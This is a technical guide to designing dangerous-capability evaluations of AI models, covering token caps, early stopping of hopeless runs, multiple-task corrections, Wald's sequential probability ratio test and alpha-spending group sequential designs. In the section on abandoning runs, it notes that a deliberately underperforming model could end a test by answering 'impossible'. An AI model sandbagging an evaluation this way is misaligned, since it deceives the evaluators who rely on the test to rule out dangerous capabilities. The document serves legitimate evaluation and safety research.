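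In this example, long attempts are the better way to find a success only if the success rate at the high cap is above 18%. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. With those figures, 25 short attempts would produce at least one success 72% of the time, against 30% for a single long attempt using the same number of tokens. Short attempts do badly when the task takes longer than they allow, and the evaluator often doesn't know beforehand whether it will.

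Four long attempts also can't rule much out. A model with a 68% success rate fails four times in a row about 1% of the time, so four failures exclude only success rates above 68% at 99% confidence. To exclude a 10% rate at the same confidence, the evaluator still needs 44 straight failures, which could use 2.2 billion tokens at 50 million per attempt. Raising the token cap makes each attempt more informative about a well-funded attacker but doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed.

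### Abandoning a run that looks hopeless

If a run ends as soon as the model succeeds, failures use a large share of the tokens, because many of them continue to the cap. Ending hopeless runs early would reduce the compute needed for a high cap. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model as a monitor, which read a coding agent's recent steps and predicted whether it would fail. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved 15% to 20% of all tokens across four models. A simple step limit that stopped the same share of these runs saved 10% to 12%. When the monitor was allowed to stop 25% of them, it saved 32% to 50%.

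The evaluator could instead ask the model during an attempt whether the task is still possible, and stop if it answers "impossible". *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models overestimated their chances of success and usually recognised failure late. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a model that is deliberately underperforming could also easily end the test by answering "impossible".

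Abandoning runs early lowers the measured success rate, and a loss rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) set their monitor to lose at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. When GPT-5.6 Luna attempted the tasks, the monitor lost 1% of these runs on SWE-bench Verified but 28% (40 of 144) on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which cut the model's measured success rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 68% to 49%. The cost per solved task still fell by 24%, so the monitor would be useful to a company paying for working code, but it would badly mislead an evaluator trying to rule out a capability.

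In the running example, losing 5% of successes turns a 10% success rate into 9.5% and raises the chance of a miss from 0.98% to 1.4%. Five more attempts would bring that chance back below 1% but slightly increase false alarms. Losing 28% of successes raises the chance of a miss to 6.2% without the evaluator knowing.

Some runs that look hopeless recover, partly because agents change their approach. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored how well various signs of uncertainty separated failures from successes on long web-research tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Halfway through a run, no signal averaged above 0.60. At the end, the model's stated confidence scored 0.85 on average. In 87% of runs on one benchmark, the agent had dropped its line of search at least once, so its earlier doubts concerned a plan it no longer followed. Early doubts about a cyberattack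 could become outdated in much the same way if the intruder finds a new password late in the attack.

Each additional check can stop more runs that would have succeeded. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, note that two checks that each keep 98% of successful runs may together keep only 96%. They also calculate that certifying with 95% confidence that a rule keeps 99% of successful runs takes at least 299 successful runs, and an evaluation of a dangerous capability may have none.

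Some runs are safe to end early, such as those in which the model has irreversibly locked itself out of the target. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when another model judged that at least three consecutive submissions were equivalent. This rule ended more than 90% of the no-feedback runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, though they warn that the judging model's reliability may vary between benchmarks.

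For less certain cases, the evaluator can borrow an idea from Lotan and colleagues, who choose at random which runs to continue and weight the results to account for the runs they stop. For example, an evaluator might continue a random quarter of the flagged runs to the cap and count each success among them four times. The estimated success rate is then correct on average, but the three-success threshold doesn't apply because the weighted count no longer follows the binomial distribution. A simpler policy is to abandon runs freely while looking for a first success, but base a verdict of "absent" only on runs that were allowed to reach the cap.

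### Testing several tasks at once

Adding tasks covers more of the ways a model could cause harm, but each new task adds another chance of error. Suppose the evaluator applies the 81-attempt plan to ten tasks, and the model's true success rate is 1% on each. Each task has a 4.8% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one across the ten is 1 − 0.952¹⁰ = 39%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of tasks. It works even when the tasks are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With ten tasks, each may have a false-alarm probability of only 0.5%. Keeping the miss probability at 1% then takes 127 attempts per task and a threshold of six successes, which raises the total from 810 attempts to 1,270.

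Whether to correct for testing several tasks depends on the claim. "Present on any task" is the right claim when success on one task would be enough to cause harm, as when the tasks are ten separate ways into the same network. Each task adds another chance of a false alarm, so the correction is necessary unless a success can't be luck. Misses don't require a correction, because the evaluator wrongly concludes "absent" only by missing the capability on every task where the model is dangerous.

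If the harm requires every skill, such as getting in, moving between machines and extracting the data, the claim should be "present on every task". The chances of a miss then add up across tasks, so with ten tasks and a 1% chance of a miss on each, a fully capable model fails to get the verdict "present" up to 10% of the time. False alarms need no correction, because a model that lacks even one skill can get that verdict only by passing that skill's task by luck. An evaluator who publishes a separate verdict for each task and wants all of them to be right has to correct for both errors.

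An evaluator can't answer either question from an average over tasks. A model that always solves one of 71 exercises and never solves the others averages 1.4%, which looks harmless even if that exercise is the one that matters.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five attempts succeeded, to exclude lucky successes. If these occur in 1% of attempts, the rule has a 7% chance of giving at least one false alarm across 71 tasks, compared with 97% if a single success were enough. But it also has a 92% chance of missing a task that the model completes in 10% of attempts. The rule suits their purpose of comparing generations of models, though it would be a poor way to show that a model lacks a capability.

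### Choosing the cap, then the number of attempts

The evaluator should first ask how much the people the claim is about could spend on one attempt. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Many criminals could afford that, so a claim that a model can't help them needs a cap at least this high, and a higher one if prices are falling.

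The next step is to run a small pilot at the highest cap the budget allows and record how many tokens the model had used at each success. The evaluator can then apply lower caps to the finished runs, as *Beyond Success Rate* does with budgets, and plot the success rate against the cap without rerunning anything. This works only if the model doesn't pace itself to fit the budget it was told about.

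If the model is still succeeding in the second half of its token allowance, the allowance is too small. The evaluator should raise it or limit the claim to that number of tokens. A few attempts at one task can't show that the success rate has stopped rising with more tokens, so the pilot should include related tasks that the model sometimes solves. If the model solves none of the tasks, the evaluator can roughly estimate the tokens required from the time a human expert needs. Completed steps can show whether the model is still making progress when it runs out of tokens.

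AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the token budget with the lowest cost per success. This is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but that budget can be too low for ruling out a capability. Cost per success starts to rise when extra tokens produce few additional successes, and those few may be the ones that show the model has the capability.

After fixing the cap, the evaluator sets the tolerable and dangerous rates for attempts of that length. A longer attempt may allow more guesses, so a tolerable rate measured at 2.5 million tokens may be too low at 50 million. The evaluator then chooses what to claim across tasks, corrects the error limits, and calculates the number of attempts. The pilot attempts should not count towards the verdict, because the evaluator used them to choose the design.

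At AISI's average price, 81 attempts at one task would cost about $810, and the corrected plan for ten tasks would cost about $12,700. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can test fewer tasks or accept a higher dangerous rate, and state that choice in the claim. Lowering the cap would save as much, but the verdict would then apply only to attackers who give up sooner.

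## Testing after every attempt: the sequential probability ratio test

The fixed plan in the running example calls for 81 attempts, even if the model fails the first 60. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every attempt, can often stop much sooner. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Wald designed it in April 1943. He described it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

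### The running score

After each attempt, the evaluator computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the success rate is p1, divided by their probability if it is p0. With s successes and f failures,

likelihood ratio = (p1 / p0)ˢ · ((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))ᶠ

In the running example, a success multiplies the ratio by 10 and a failure by 10/11, the same factors that update the odds of presence. Taking the natural logarithm turns this into a running score that starts at zero:

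score = 2.303s − 0.095f

The evaluator declares the capability present when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), declares it absent when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise runs another attempt. With a 5% limit on false alarms (α) and a 1% limit on misses (β), these boundaries are ln(0.99/0.05) = 2.986 and ln(0.01/0.95) = −4.554.

Suppose the model fails four times and succeeds on the fifth attempt. The score is then 2.303 − 4 × 0.095 = 1.92. Ten more failures bring it down to 0.97, and a success on attempt 16 lifts it to 3.27, so the evaluator stops and declares the capability present.

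Nobody needs to compute logarithms during the evaluation, because the boundaries translate into attempt numbers.

| Successes so far | "Present" if the latest success came by attempt | "Absent" on reaching attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 48 |
| 1 | – | 73 |
| 2 | 18 | 99 |
| 3 | 44 | 124 |
| 4 | 69 | 149 |
| 5 | 94 | 174 |

When successes are plotted against failures, the two boundaries are parallel lines. The simplest case is a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) explain in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* that, in this case, Wald's test with equal boundaries means tossing the coin until one side leads by a set number.

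### Where the boundaries come from

A short argument, set out in the MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), links the boundaries to the error rates. Consider every sequence of results that ends in "present". The likelihood ratio has reached 0.99/0.05 = 19.8, so each of these sequences is at least 19.8 times as probable at a 10% success rate as at a 1% rate. The same must hold for their total probability. If a is the test's actual false-alarm probability and b its actual miss probability, then

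1 − b ≥ 19.8a

The same reasoning for sequences that end in "absent" gives

b ≤ (0.01/0.95) · (1 − a)

If the score always landed exactly on a boundary, both lines would be equations, with the solution a = 5% and b = 1%. The argument also depends on the test ending eventually, which it does because the chance that it is still running shrinks at least geometrically with the number of attempts.

In practice the score usually jumps past the boundary, so the actual error rates only approximate the targets α and β. The two inequalities still cap the false alarm rate at α/(1 − β), which is 5.05% here, and the miss rate at β/(1 − α), which is 1.05%. The two actual error rates also can't sum to more than α + β, so at most one of them can exceed its target (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*).

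*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) points out that without the lower boundary, the likelihood ratio is a product of e-values and the test is anytime-valid.

### How many attempts to expect

Wald also showed that the expected final score equals the expected number of attempts times the average change in score per attempt. At a 10% success rate, the average change is 0.1 × 2.303 − 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.144. If the score stops exactly on a boundary, it ends at 2.986 in 99% of evaluations and at −4.554 in 1%, for an average of 2.910. The expected number of attempts is 2.910/0.144, or about 20.

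At a 1% rate, the average change in the score is −0.071 and the average final score is −4.177, so the test takes about 59 attempts on average. At a 3.97% rate, the average change is zero, so the identity can't be used to find the number of attempts, but the squared score can. Its expected final value, 2.986 × 4.554 = 13.6, equals the expected number of attempts times the average squared change, 0.219, which gives about 62 attempts.

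All three figures are well below 81, but they don't account for how far the score passes the boundary. Exact averages can be computed by tracking the probability of each remaining success count after every attempt and removing each count when it reaches a boundary. The table compares these averages with those of the fixed plan when it stops as soon as a third success or a 79th failure settles the verdict.

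| True success rate | Wald's test, approximate | Wald's test, exact | Fixed plan, stopped once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 48 | 79 |
| 1% | 59 | 62 | 79 |
| 4% | 62 | 80 | 61 |
| 10% | 20 | 26 | 30 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Wald's test saves the most when the model lacks the capability. If the model never succeeds, Wald's test ends after 48 attempts and the fixed plan after 79, a difference of 3.1 billion tokens at 100 million per attempt. When the model succeeds 10% of the time, stopping the fixed plan at the third success is almost as quick as Wald's test. At a 4% success rate, the fixed plan is quicker.

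Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, used Wald's test to detect whether an update has made an AI agent worse, in a setting where each run may cost $5 to $15. In one example, the evaluator wants to know whether a 90% pass rate has dropped to 80%. A fixed sample would take 109 runs, according to the paper, while Wald's test would take an expected 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The 34 looks like a mistake, since the paper's own formula gives about 54 runs in either case, which is still about half the fixed sample. The paper also states that the usual boundaries keep both error rates within their limits, which is only approximately true.

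### Overshoot

Overshoot is the amount by which the score passes a boundary when the test stops. In the running example, it can be much larger at the upper boundary than at the lower one. A failure lowers the score by only 0.095, so the score can't fall far below the lower boundary, but a success raises it by 2.303. Two successes in the first two attempts take the score to 4.605 and the likelihood ratio to 100, when 19.8 would have been enough to stop.

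Because of this extra evidence, the exact false-alarm probability is only 2.3%, less than half the evaluator's 5% limit. The exact miss probability is 1.004%, which exceeds the 1% limit by a trivial amount but still violates a guarantee of at most 1%.

Fischer and Ramdas note that common software packages use the approximate boundaries anyway. They describe a safe alternative: stop when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α or falls to β, which are 20 and 0.01 in the running example. The change requires very little extra testing. A verdict of "absent" now takes 49 straight failures instead of 48, or 74 attempts with one success instead of 73, and the miss probability falls to 0.92%.

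The safe boundaries still leave much of the false-alarm allowance unused. An evaluator who computes the exact errors can lower the upper boundary from 2.986 to 2.31, so that a second success by attempt 26, rather than attempt 18, means "present". This raises the false-alarm probability to 3.8%, keeps the miss probability just under 1%, and shortens the average test at a 10% success rate from 26 attempts to 23. The boundary can't go much lower, because below 2.303 a success on the first attempt would end the test.

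Fischer and Ramdas propose a more general remedy. Before each attempt, their method calculates how far the likelihood ratio's next value would overshoot the boundary and raises the ratio to compensate. This keeps both error rates within their limits, and in all their simulations it needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate test. Most evaluators won't need this method, because the exact error rates are simple to compute for success and failure data.

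### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald's first argument for the efficiency of his test ignored overshoot. Wald and Wolfowitz gave the full proof in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948). They proved that a sequential probability ratio test of p0 against p1 needs no more attempts on average than any other test whose false-alarm and miss probabilities are both at least as low. This holds when the success rate is exactly p0 and when it is exactly p1.

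The MIT notes call this unexpectedly strong. No test can finish sooner at one of the two rates without making more errors, even if it takes longer at the other.

Intuitively, the result holds because past attempts can't be undone. Two evaluations with the same score have the same evidence and the same prospects from further attempts, whether they have used 10 attempts or 100. The decision to continue should therefore depend only on the score, which is why the boundaries stay level. Pabbaraju and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for the symmetric coin by treating a stopping rule as a colouring of the grid of heads and tails, with one colour for each verdict and one for "toss again". They turn any colouring into Wald's parallel lines through small changes that never appreciably increase the combined penalty for errors and tosses.

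The theorem has three limits that matter to an evaluator. First, it covers only the success rates p0 and p1, so another test can be quicker at other rates, as the fixed plan is at 4%. Second, it covers only the average length of a run, so some runs can be very long. Third, it compares Wald's test only with tests that match its actual error rates, which here are 2.3% and 1.0% rather than the 5% and 1% the evaluator asked for. A test that uses more of the 5% allowance can therefore be shorter, as the one with its upper boundary at 2.31 is.

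Wald showed that no test with error limits of 5% and 1% can average fewer than 20.1 attempts at a 10% success rate or 58.6 at a 1% rate, the same figures as the approximation above. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that how far a test's average length exceeds the minimum for its actual error rates depends on how much the overshoot varies. For the standard boundaries at a 10% success rate, that minimum is 25.5 attempts and the test averages 26.4, so the variation adds less than one attempt.

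### When the true rate lies between the two

Wald's test can take a long time if the model's success rate is near 4%. At that rate, the effects of successes and failures on the score cancel out on average, so the score reaches a boundary only by chance. About 11% of these evaluations are still running after 149 attempts, and 1% last about 300. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make language model evaluation cheaper, warns that the savings from sequential methods depend on how hard the case is.

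The test uses the most attempts when the true success rate is between 1% and 10%, where the verdict matters least. The evaluator chose those two rates because either verdict is acceptable between them. At 4%, the test returns "present" 55% of the time and "absent" 45%.

*Some Properties of Generalized Sequential Probability Ratio Tests* (Kiefer and Weiss, 1957) studies tests that minimise the expected number of attempts at a success rate other than the two being compared. The Kiefer-Weiss problem is to keep both error rates within their limits while minimising the largest expected number of attempts across all possible success rates. Its solution uses boundaries that move towards each other, so the test needs less evidence to stop the longer it runs.

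Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov computed such tests for success and failure data in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem for sampling from a Bernoulli* (2021). The table shows their results for named rates of 5% and 15% and a true rate of about 8.7%, with both error probabilities limited to 1%.

| Test | Average attempts | Exceeded in 1% of evaluations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
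| Wald's test | 173 | 660 | none |
| Kiefer-Weiss test | 134 | 244 | 302 |
| Fixed number of attempts | 181 | – | 181 |

With both error rates limited to 0.1%, Wald's test averages 388 attempts at the difficult rate, more than the fixed plan's 322. Novikov and colleagues call its longest runs catastrophic. They also point out that the worst-case average has limited practical importance, because the test is about equally likely to reach either verdict at such a rate, and that performance at the two named rates matters more. The longest runs still matter to an evaluator with a hard limit on compute.

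Finding the exact Kiefer-Weiss boundaries takes a computer search, and Novikov and colleagues supply code for it. Huffman (1980) found that a simpler rule, the 2-SPRT, comes very close to the best possible worst case. The 2-SPRT compares an intermediate success rate with each of the named rates and stops once the results make one of them sufficiently implausible.

### Cutting the test off at a maximum budget

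The easiest way to prevent very long runs is to set a maximum number of attempts beforehand. The evaluator must also decide in advance what to declare if the score is still between the boundaries when the run reaches that maximum.

If the maximum is 81 attempts and the evaluator settles unfinished cases with the fixed plan's rule, under which three or more successes mean "present", the false-alarm probability becomes 5.2% and the miss probability 1.4%, both above their limits. The fixed plan's error probabilities were already just under those limits, and stopping early adds errors that the fixed plan would have avoided. For instance, a model with a 1% success rate might succeed twice in its first 18 attempts, which would end the sequential test with a verdict of "present", even if it would have failed every remaining attempt and been judged "absent" under the fixed plan.

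The evaluator could instead report an unfinished case as "not ruled out". False alarms then fall to 2.2% and misses to 0.88%, because the evaluator declares "present" or "absent" only when the test reaches a boundary. But 13% of evaluations end without a verdict if the true rate is 1%, 36% if it is 4% and 4% if it is 10%.

Designers of clinical trials face the same choice. *Binomial SPRT*, a guide to the trial software gsDesign, works through a drug trial that monitors up to 75 patients for serious rashes, treating a 4% rate as normal and a 10% rate as unacceptable. The low maximum keeps the trial affordable, but the trial often ends without settling whether the drug is safe. In the guide's results, this happens in 21% of trials if the true rate is 4%, 42% if it is 8% and 33% if it is 10%.

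Raising the maximum number of attempts can restore a definite verdict. With the standard boundaries, the smallest maximum that works in the running example is 121. If the test reaches it, the evaluator declares the capability "present" with four or more successes and "absent" with three or fewer. The false-alarm probability is then 3.8% and the miss probability just under 1%. The test takes an average of 61 attempts at a 1% success rate, 67 at 4% and 26 at 10%. The evaluator has to reserve compute for 40 more attempts than the fixed plan needs, but will usually have much of it left over.

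Other designs adjust the test so that setting a maximum sample size doesn't raise the error rates. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) does this and compares the modified test with a fixed sample of the maximum size. For a test of an average, the modified test used about 70% to 80% of the maximum when the effect was large enough that the fixed sample would miss it at most 5% of the time. It used 85% to 90% for effects that the fixed sample would miss about half the time.

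### One attempt at a time, or many at once

Wald's test suits an evaluator who runs compute-heavy attempts one after another. Each result arrives before the next attempt starts, so stopping early saves the tokens the remaining attempts would have used. The test is much less suitable for a laboratory with spare machines and a deadline. If each attempt takes five hours, 48 straight failures take ten days when run one at a time, whereas 81 machines could finish the fixed plan in five hours.

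Running attempts in parallel also makes it easy to count the results in the wrong order. Many failures run to the token cap and arrive late, so the first results contain too many successes. An evaluator who updates the score in order of arrival will raise too many false alarms. The evaluator should instead add attempts to the score in the order they started.

The evaluator can still sometimes stop before every attempt has finished. The gsDesign guide notes that if a trial crosses the upper boundary with all incomplete cases counted as safe, the finding stands, because the missing results can only add adverse events. Similarly, in a capability evaluation, the evaluator can count unfinished attempts as failures and stop if the result is still "present". To conclude "absent", the evaluator has to wait for the unfinished attempts, since one late success can cancel 24 failures.

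If the attempts run in large batches, the evaluator can check the score only after each batch. The argument for the boundaries still holds, but the score overshoots them further and more attempts are wasted, so rules designed for batches are usually better.

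## Checking in batches: alpha-spending functions

An evaluator with 27 machines can run the fixed plan's 81 attempts in three batches. If each attempt takes up to five hours, the plan takes at most 15 hours, and the evaluator can stop early after the first or second batch. Statisticians call this a group sequential test. The evaluator sets a maximum number of attempts, checks the results after each batch, and divides the total permitted false-alarm probability among the checks.

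### The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

Pocock's rule applies the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a threshold in 1979 that starts very strict and relaxes as data accumulate. *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture notes on clinical trials, gives both thresholds for five equally spaced looks. The test statistic is again the surplus of successes, measured in standard deviations. The total false-alarm probability is 2.5% for a one-sided test, equivalent to 5% for a two-sided test.

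| Look | Pocock: statistic needed | Pocock: p-value needed | O'Brien-Fleming: statistic needed | O'Brien-Fleming: p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 0.79% | 4.562 | 0.00025% |
| 2 | 2.413 | 0.79% | 3.226 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 2.413 | 0.79% | 2.634 | 0.42% |
| 4 | 2.413 | 0.79% | 2.281 | 1.13% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 0.79% | 2.040 | 2.07% |

The O'Brien-Fleming threshold at look i is 4.562/√i. The standard deviation of the count grows in proportion to √i, so the two cancel and stopping requires the same surplus of successes at every look. A surplus that large is very unlikely after one batch but much more likely after five.

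An older rule, named after Haybittle and Peto, requires a p-value below 0.1% at every early look and leaves almost the whole allowance for the last. It is simple and works whatever the timing of the looks, but the strength of evidence it requires drops abruptly at the end. Results could fall short at the fourth look, get weaker, and still pass at the fifth and last. According to the lecture notes, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is the steepest one that avoids this.

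A single test at the end would need a test statistic of 1.960 to reach significance. O'Brien-Fleming's final threshold is close to that, so the early looks reduce statistical power only slightly. In the notes' example of a trial with four looks, each group needs 165 patients without early stopping, 168 with O'Brien-Fleming-type looks and 195 with Pocock-type looks. According to the notes, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

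Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026), in *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, reach a different view by measuring the average sample size when the effect is real. They searched by computer for the thresholds that minimise this average. Their tests needed 5% to 10% fewer observations than Pocock's and 25% to 35% fewer than O'Brien-Fleming's, usually because they used much of the allowance early. The lecture notes instead compare how many patients a trial must plan for, which may matter more to an evaluator who must reserve compute in advance.

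### Spending the allowance

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries require a fixed number of equally spaced looks. In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed a more flexible method. The evaluator chooses an alpha-spending function, f(t), which says how much of the permitted false-alarm probability may be used up by each point of the evaluation. Here t is the information fraction, which for independent attempts is the number completed divided by the planned maximum:

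t = n / N

The function starts at f(0) = 0, never decreases, and reaches alpha at t = 1. Lan and DeMets gave two versions that approximate the older boundaries:

Pocock-type: f(t) = α · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming-type: f(t) = 2 · [1 − Φ(z/√t)]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. For α = 5%, z is 1.960, and halfway through an evaluation the Pocock-type function allows a cumulative false-positive probability of 3.1%, while the O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows 0.56%.

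At each look, the evaluator chooses the lowest success count that keeps the total false-alarm probability so far at or below f(t). Because the limit applies to the running total, any unused allowance carries over to the next look.

This method can fix the twenty-attempt evaluation from the first section, which had looks after ten and twenty attempts and a tolerable rate of 30%. A model that succeeds at that rate has a 4.7% chance of at least six successes in ten attempts, a 1.1% chance of at least seven and a 0.16% chance of at least eight. The Pocock-type function therefore requires seven at the first look, and the O'Brien-Fleming-type function requires eight. The table shows the resulting plans, with misses calculated for a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

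| Rule | Successes needed in 10 | Successes needed in 20 | False alarm | Miss | Chance of stopping at the first look if the rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted 5% tests | 6 | 10 | 7.6% | 11% | 63% |
| Pocock-type | 7 | 11 | 2.4% | 23% | 38% |
| O'Brien-Fleming-type | 8 | 10 | 4.8% | 13% | 17% |

The O'Brien-Fleming-type plan is better here unless stopping early is very valuable. The Pocock-type plan has to raise the final threshold to eleven, because keeping it at ten would bring the false-alarm rate to 5.2%. It then leaves more than half of its allowance unused and misses capable models far more often.

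### The running example in three batches

In the running example, the looks come after 27, 54 and 81 attempts. For a model at the tolerable rate of 1%, the exact chance of at most two successes in 27 attempts is

0.99²⁷ · (1 + 27/99 + 351/99²) = 0.7623 + 0.2079 + 0.0273 = 0.9976

so the chance of at least three is 0.24%. The next table compares such chances with the allowance under each spending function.

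| Attempts | Pocock-type allowance | O'Brien-Fleming-type allowance | 2 or more successes | 3 or more | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 2.26% | 0.07% | 2.97% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| 54 | 3.82% | 1.64% | 10.18% | 1.70% | 0.21% |
| 81 | 5.00% | 5.00% | 19.45% | 4.80% | 0.90% |

Under the Pocock-type function, three is the smallest number of successes that keeps the probability of a false alarm within the allowed limit at every look, so the boundaries are 3, 3 and 3. This is the fixed plan with two earlier chances to stop. A count of successes can't fall, so a model with three successes after 27 attempts will still have at least three after 81. The early looks therefore change neither the 4.8% chance of a false alarm nor the 0.98% chance of a miss.

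The O'Brien-Fleming-type function gives boundaries of 4, 4 and 3. The boundary at attempt 54 can't be 3, because the probability of three successes by then would be 1.70%, just above the 1.64% allowance. The error probabilities again match the fixed plan's, because any model that reaches four successes early would also have met the final threshold of three. The stricter early boundaries only delay the alarm. If the true success rate is 10%, this plan takes 52 attempts on average, compared with 42 for the 3, 3, 3 plan.

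In this case, neither function improves on stopping at the third success, which needs no spending function and lets evaluators check the results after every attempt. Spending functions are useful when the early threshold can be lower than the final one, as in the twenty-attempt example, or when the measure can fall, as an average score or a difference between two models can.

They also save almost no attempts if the model lacks the capability. At a 1% success rate, the 3, 3, 3 plan uses an average of 80 of its 81 attempts. To stop sooner, the evaluator needs a lower boundary. A beta-spending function can supply one by dividing the permitted miss probability among the checks.

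### Stopping at two successes

An evaluator might want to declare the capability present if the first 27 attempts produce two successes. The Pocock-type function doesn't allow this, but a function that spends more of the 5% early would. Suppose there is no look at 54 attempts. If the final threshold stays at three, the false-alarm probability is the chance of two early successes, plus the chance of none followed by at least three in the remaining 54 attempts, plus the chance of one followed by at least two:

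0.0297 + 0.7623 × 0.0170 + 0.2079 × 0.1018 = 6.4%

This exceeds the 5% limit, so the final threshold must rise to four, which brings false alarms down to 3.5%. A model with a 10% success rate then escapes detection if it has no early successes and at most three later, or one early success and at most two later:

0.0581 × 0.1985 + 0.1744 × 0.0834 = 2.6%

The evaluator has raised the chance of a miss from 1.0% to 2.6% to get an earlier alarm. Adding a look at 54 attempts with a threshold of three lowers that chance only to 2.3%. Without that look, the evaluator needs a maximum of 95 attempts to bring the chance back under 1%. This longer plan averages 43 attempts when the success rate is 10%, which is no better than the average of 42 for the plan that waits for three successes.

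### Why the normal approximation fails at low rates

Standard group sequential software often treats the test statistic as normally distributed, which is reasonable when an evaluation has many successes and many failures. At a 1% success rate, 27 attempts produce an average of 0.27 successes with a standard deviation of 0.52. Two successes are 3.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the normal approximation puts the probability of two or more at 0.04%. The true probability is about 70 times higher. The approximation fails because the normal curve is symmetric and continuous, while the actual count is zero 76% of the time and rises only in whole steps.

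For three looks and a one-sided limit of 5%, Pocock's threshold is 1.992. In the running example, it gives success boundaries of 2, 2 and 3, and a false-alarm probability of 11.3%. If the evaluator used the normal approximation, even the O'Brien-Fleming-type function would accept two successes at the first look, although their true probability is more than 40 times the error allowed at that look.

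For small samples, the lecture notes recommend computing the p-value from a more accurate distribution and comparing it with the p-value threshold, which is 2.32% for Pocock's rule with three looks. With binomial p-values, the boundaries become 3, 3 and 4. False alarms are then safely low at 2.0%, but misses rise to 2.6% because the rule still doesn't account for how the counts at successive looks are related.

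The exact calculation avoids both problems. It tracks the probability of each success count from one look to the next and removes evaluations that have already stopped. gsDesign's *One-Sample Binomial Routines* include a function that does this for user-supplied boundaries. For the running example, the evaluator enters looks at 27, 54 and 81, an upper boundary of 3 at each, and no lower boundary until the last look. Another package, *Calculate Boundaries and Conditional Power for Single Arm Group Sequential Test*, offers both exact and normal calculations, but its designs have an upper boundary only at the final look, so they can't stop early for "present". Ham and colleagues note that earlier researchers had expressed the search for the best boundaries for success-or-failure data as a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly.

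### Moving, adding and skipping looks

If a look comes earlier or later than planned, the evaluator recalculates t and reads the new allowance from the same function. *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* describes a depression trial that planned a look with data from 67 of 134 patients but held it with data from 59, so the allowance at that look fell from 2.0% to 1.3%. In an example from gsDesign's *Spending functions*, a trial holds its third look late and skips its fourth. The allowance for the skipped look carries over to the final one, where the required statistic falls from 2.03 to 2.01.

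The planned maximum can also be wrong. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested heart drugs in people who had survived a heart attack, the monitoring board first expected a total of 425 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests. By April 1989 there had been 48, and the board lowered its estimate of the total to 300, so the information fraction was 48/300, or 16%. Of the 48, 35 were in one group, enough to cross the boundary. The board then learned that this was the group taking the drugs, which meant the drugs were causing the harm.

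Moving a look keeps false alarms within the limit, but it can increase misses. Suppose a server fault forces the evaluator in the running example to hold the first look after 20 attempts instead of 27. The Pocock-type function then allows a false-alarm probability of 1.77% at that look. Two or more successes in 20 attempts would cause a false alarm with probability 1.69%, so the first boundary falls to two. The remaining allowance is too small for a final threshold of three, and the boundaries become 2, 3 and 4. False alarms stay low at 3.1%, but misses rise from 0.98% to 2.4%. The evaluator can avoid this increase by keeping the first boundary at three, because the spending function sets only a maximum, but they should make that choice before seeing the results.

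The number and timing of looks may change because of a server fault, a deadline or spare capacity, but not because of the results. Suppose the evaluator watches the count and calls an early look after 20 attempts only if there are already two successes. Otherwise they follow the original 3, 3, 3 plan as if they had never looked. The false-alarm probability is then

0.0169 + 0.8179 × 0.0234 + 0.1652 × 0.1245 = 5.7%

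The evaluator uses the allowance for an early look when the look succeeds, but doesn't raise the final threshold when it fails. An evaluator who had to look after 20 attempts, whatever the results, would have raised the final threshold to four. The lecture notes recommend fixing the number and timing of looks in advance, although the method doesn't require it. A written schedule also makes it easier to show that the results didn't influence when the evaluator looked.

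### An application to AI benchmarks

Arviv and colleagues applied group sequential testing to 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used existing results on 14,400 questions from six datasets, added questions in batches of 100, and used Pocock spending to adjust for repeated checks. Stopping once the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate saved 80% of the questions. Tightening that limit to 2 points reduced the saving to about 70%, and tightening it to 1.5 points reduced it to about half.

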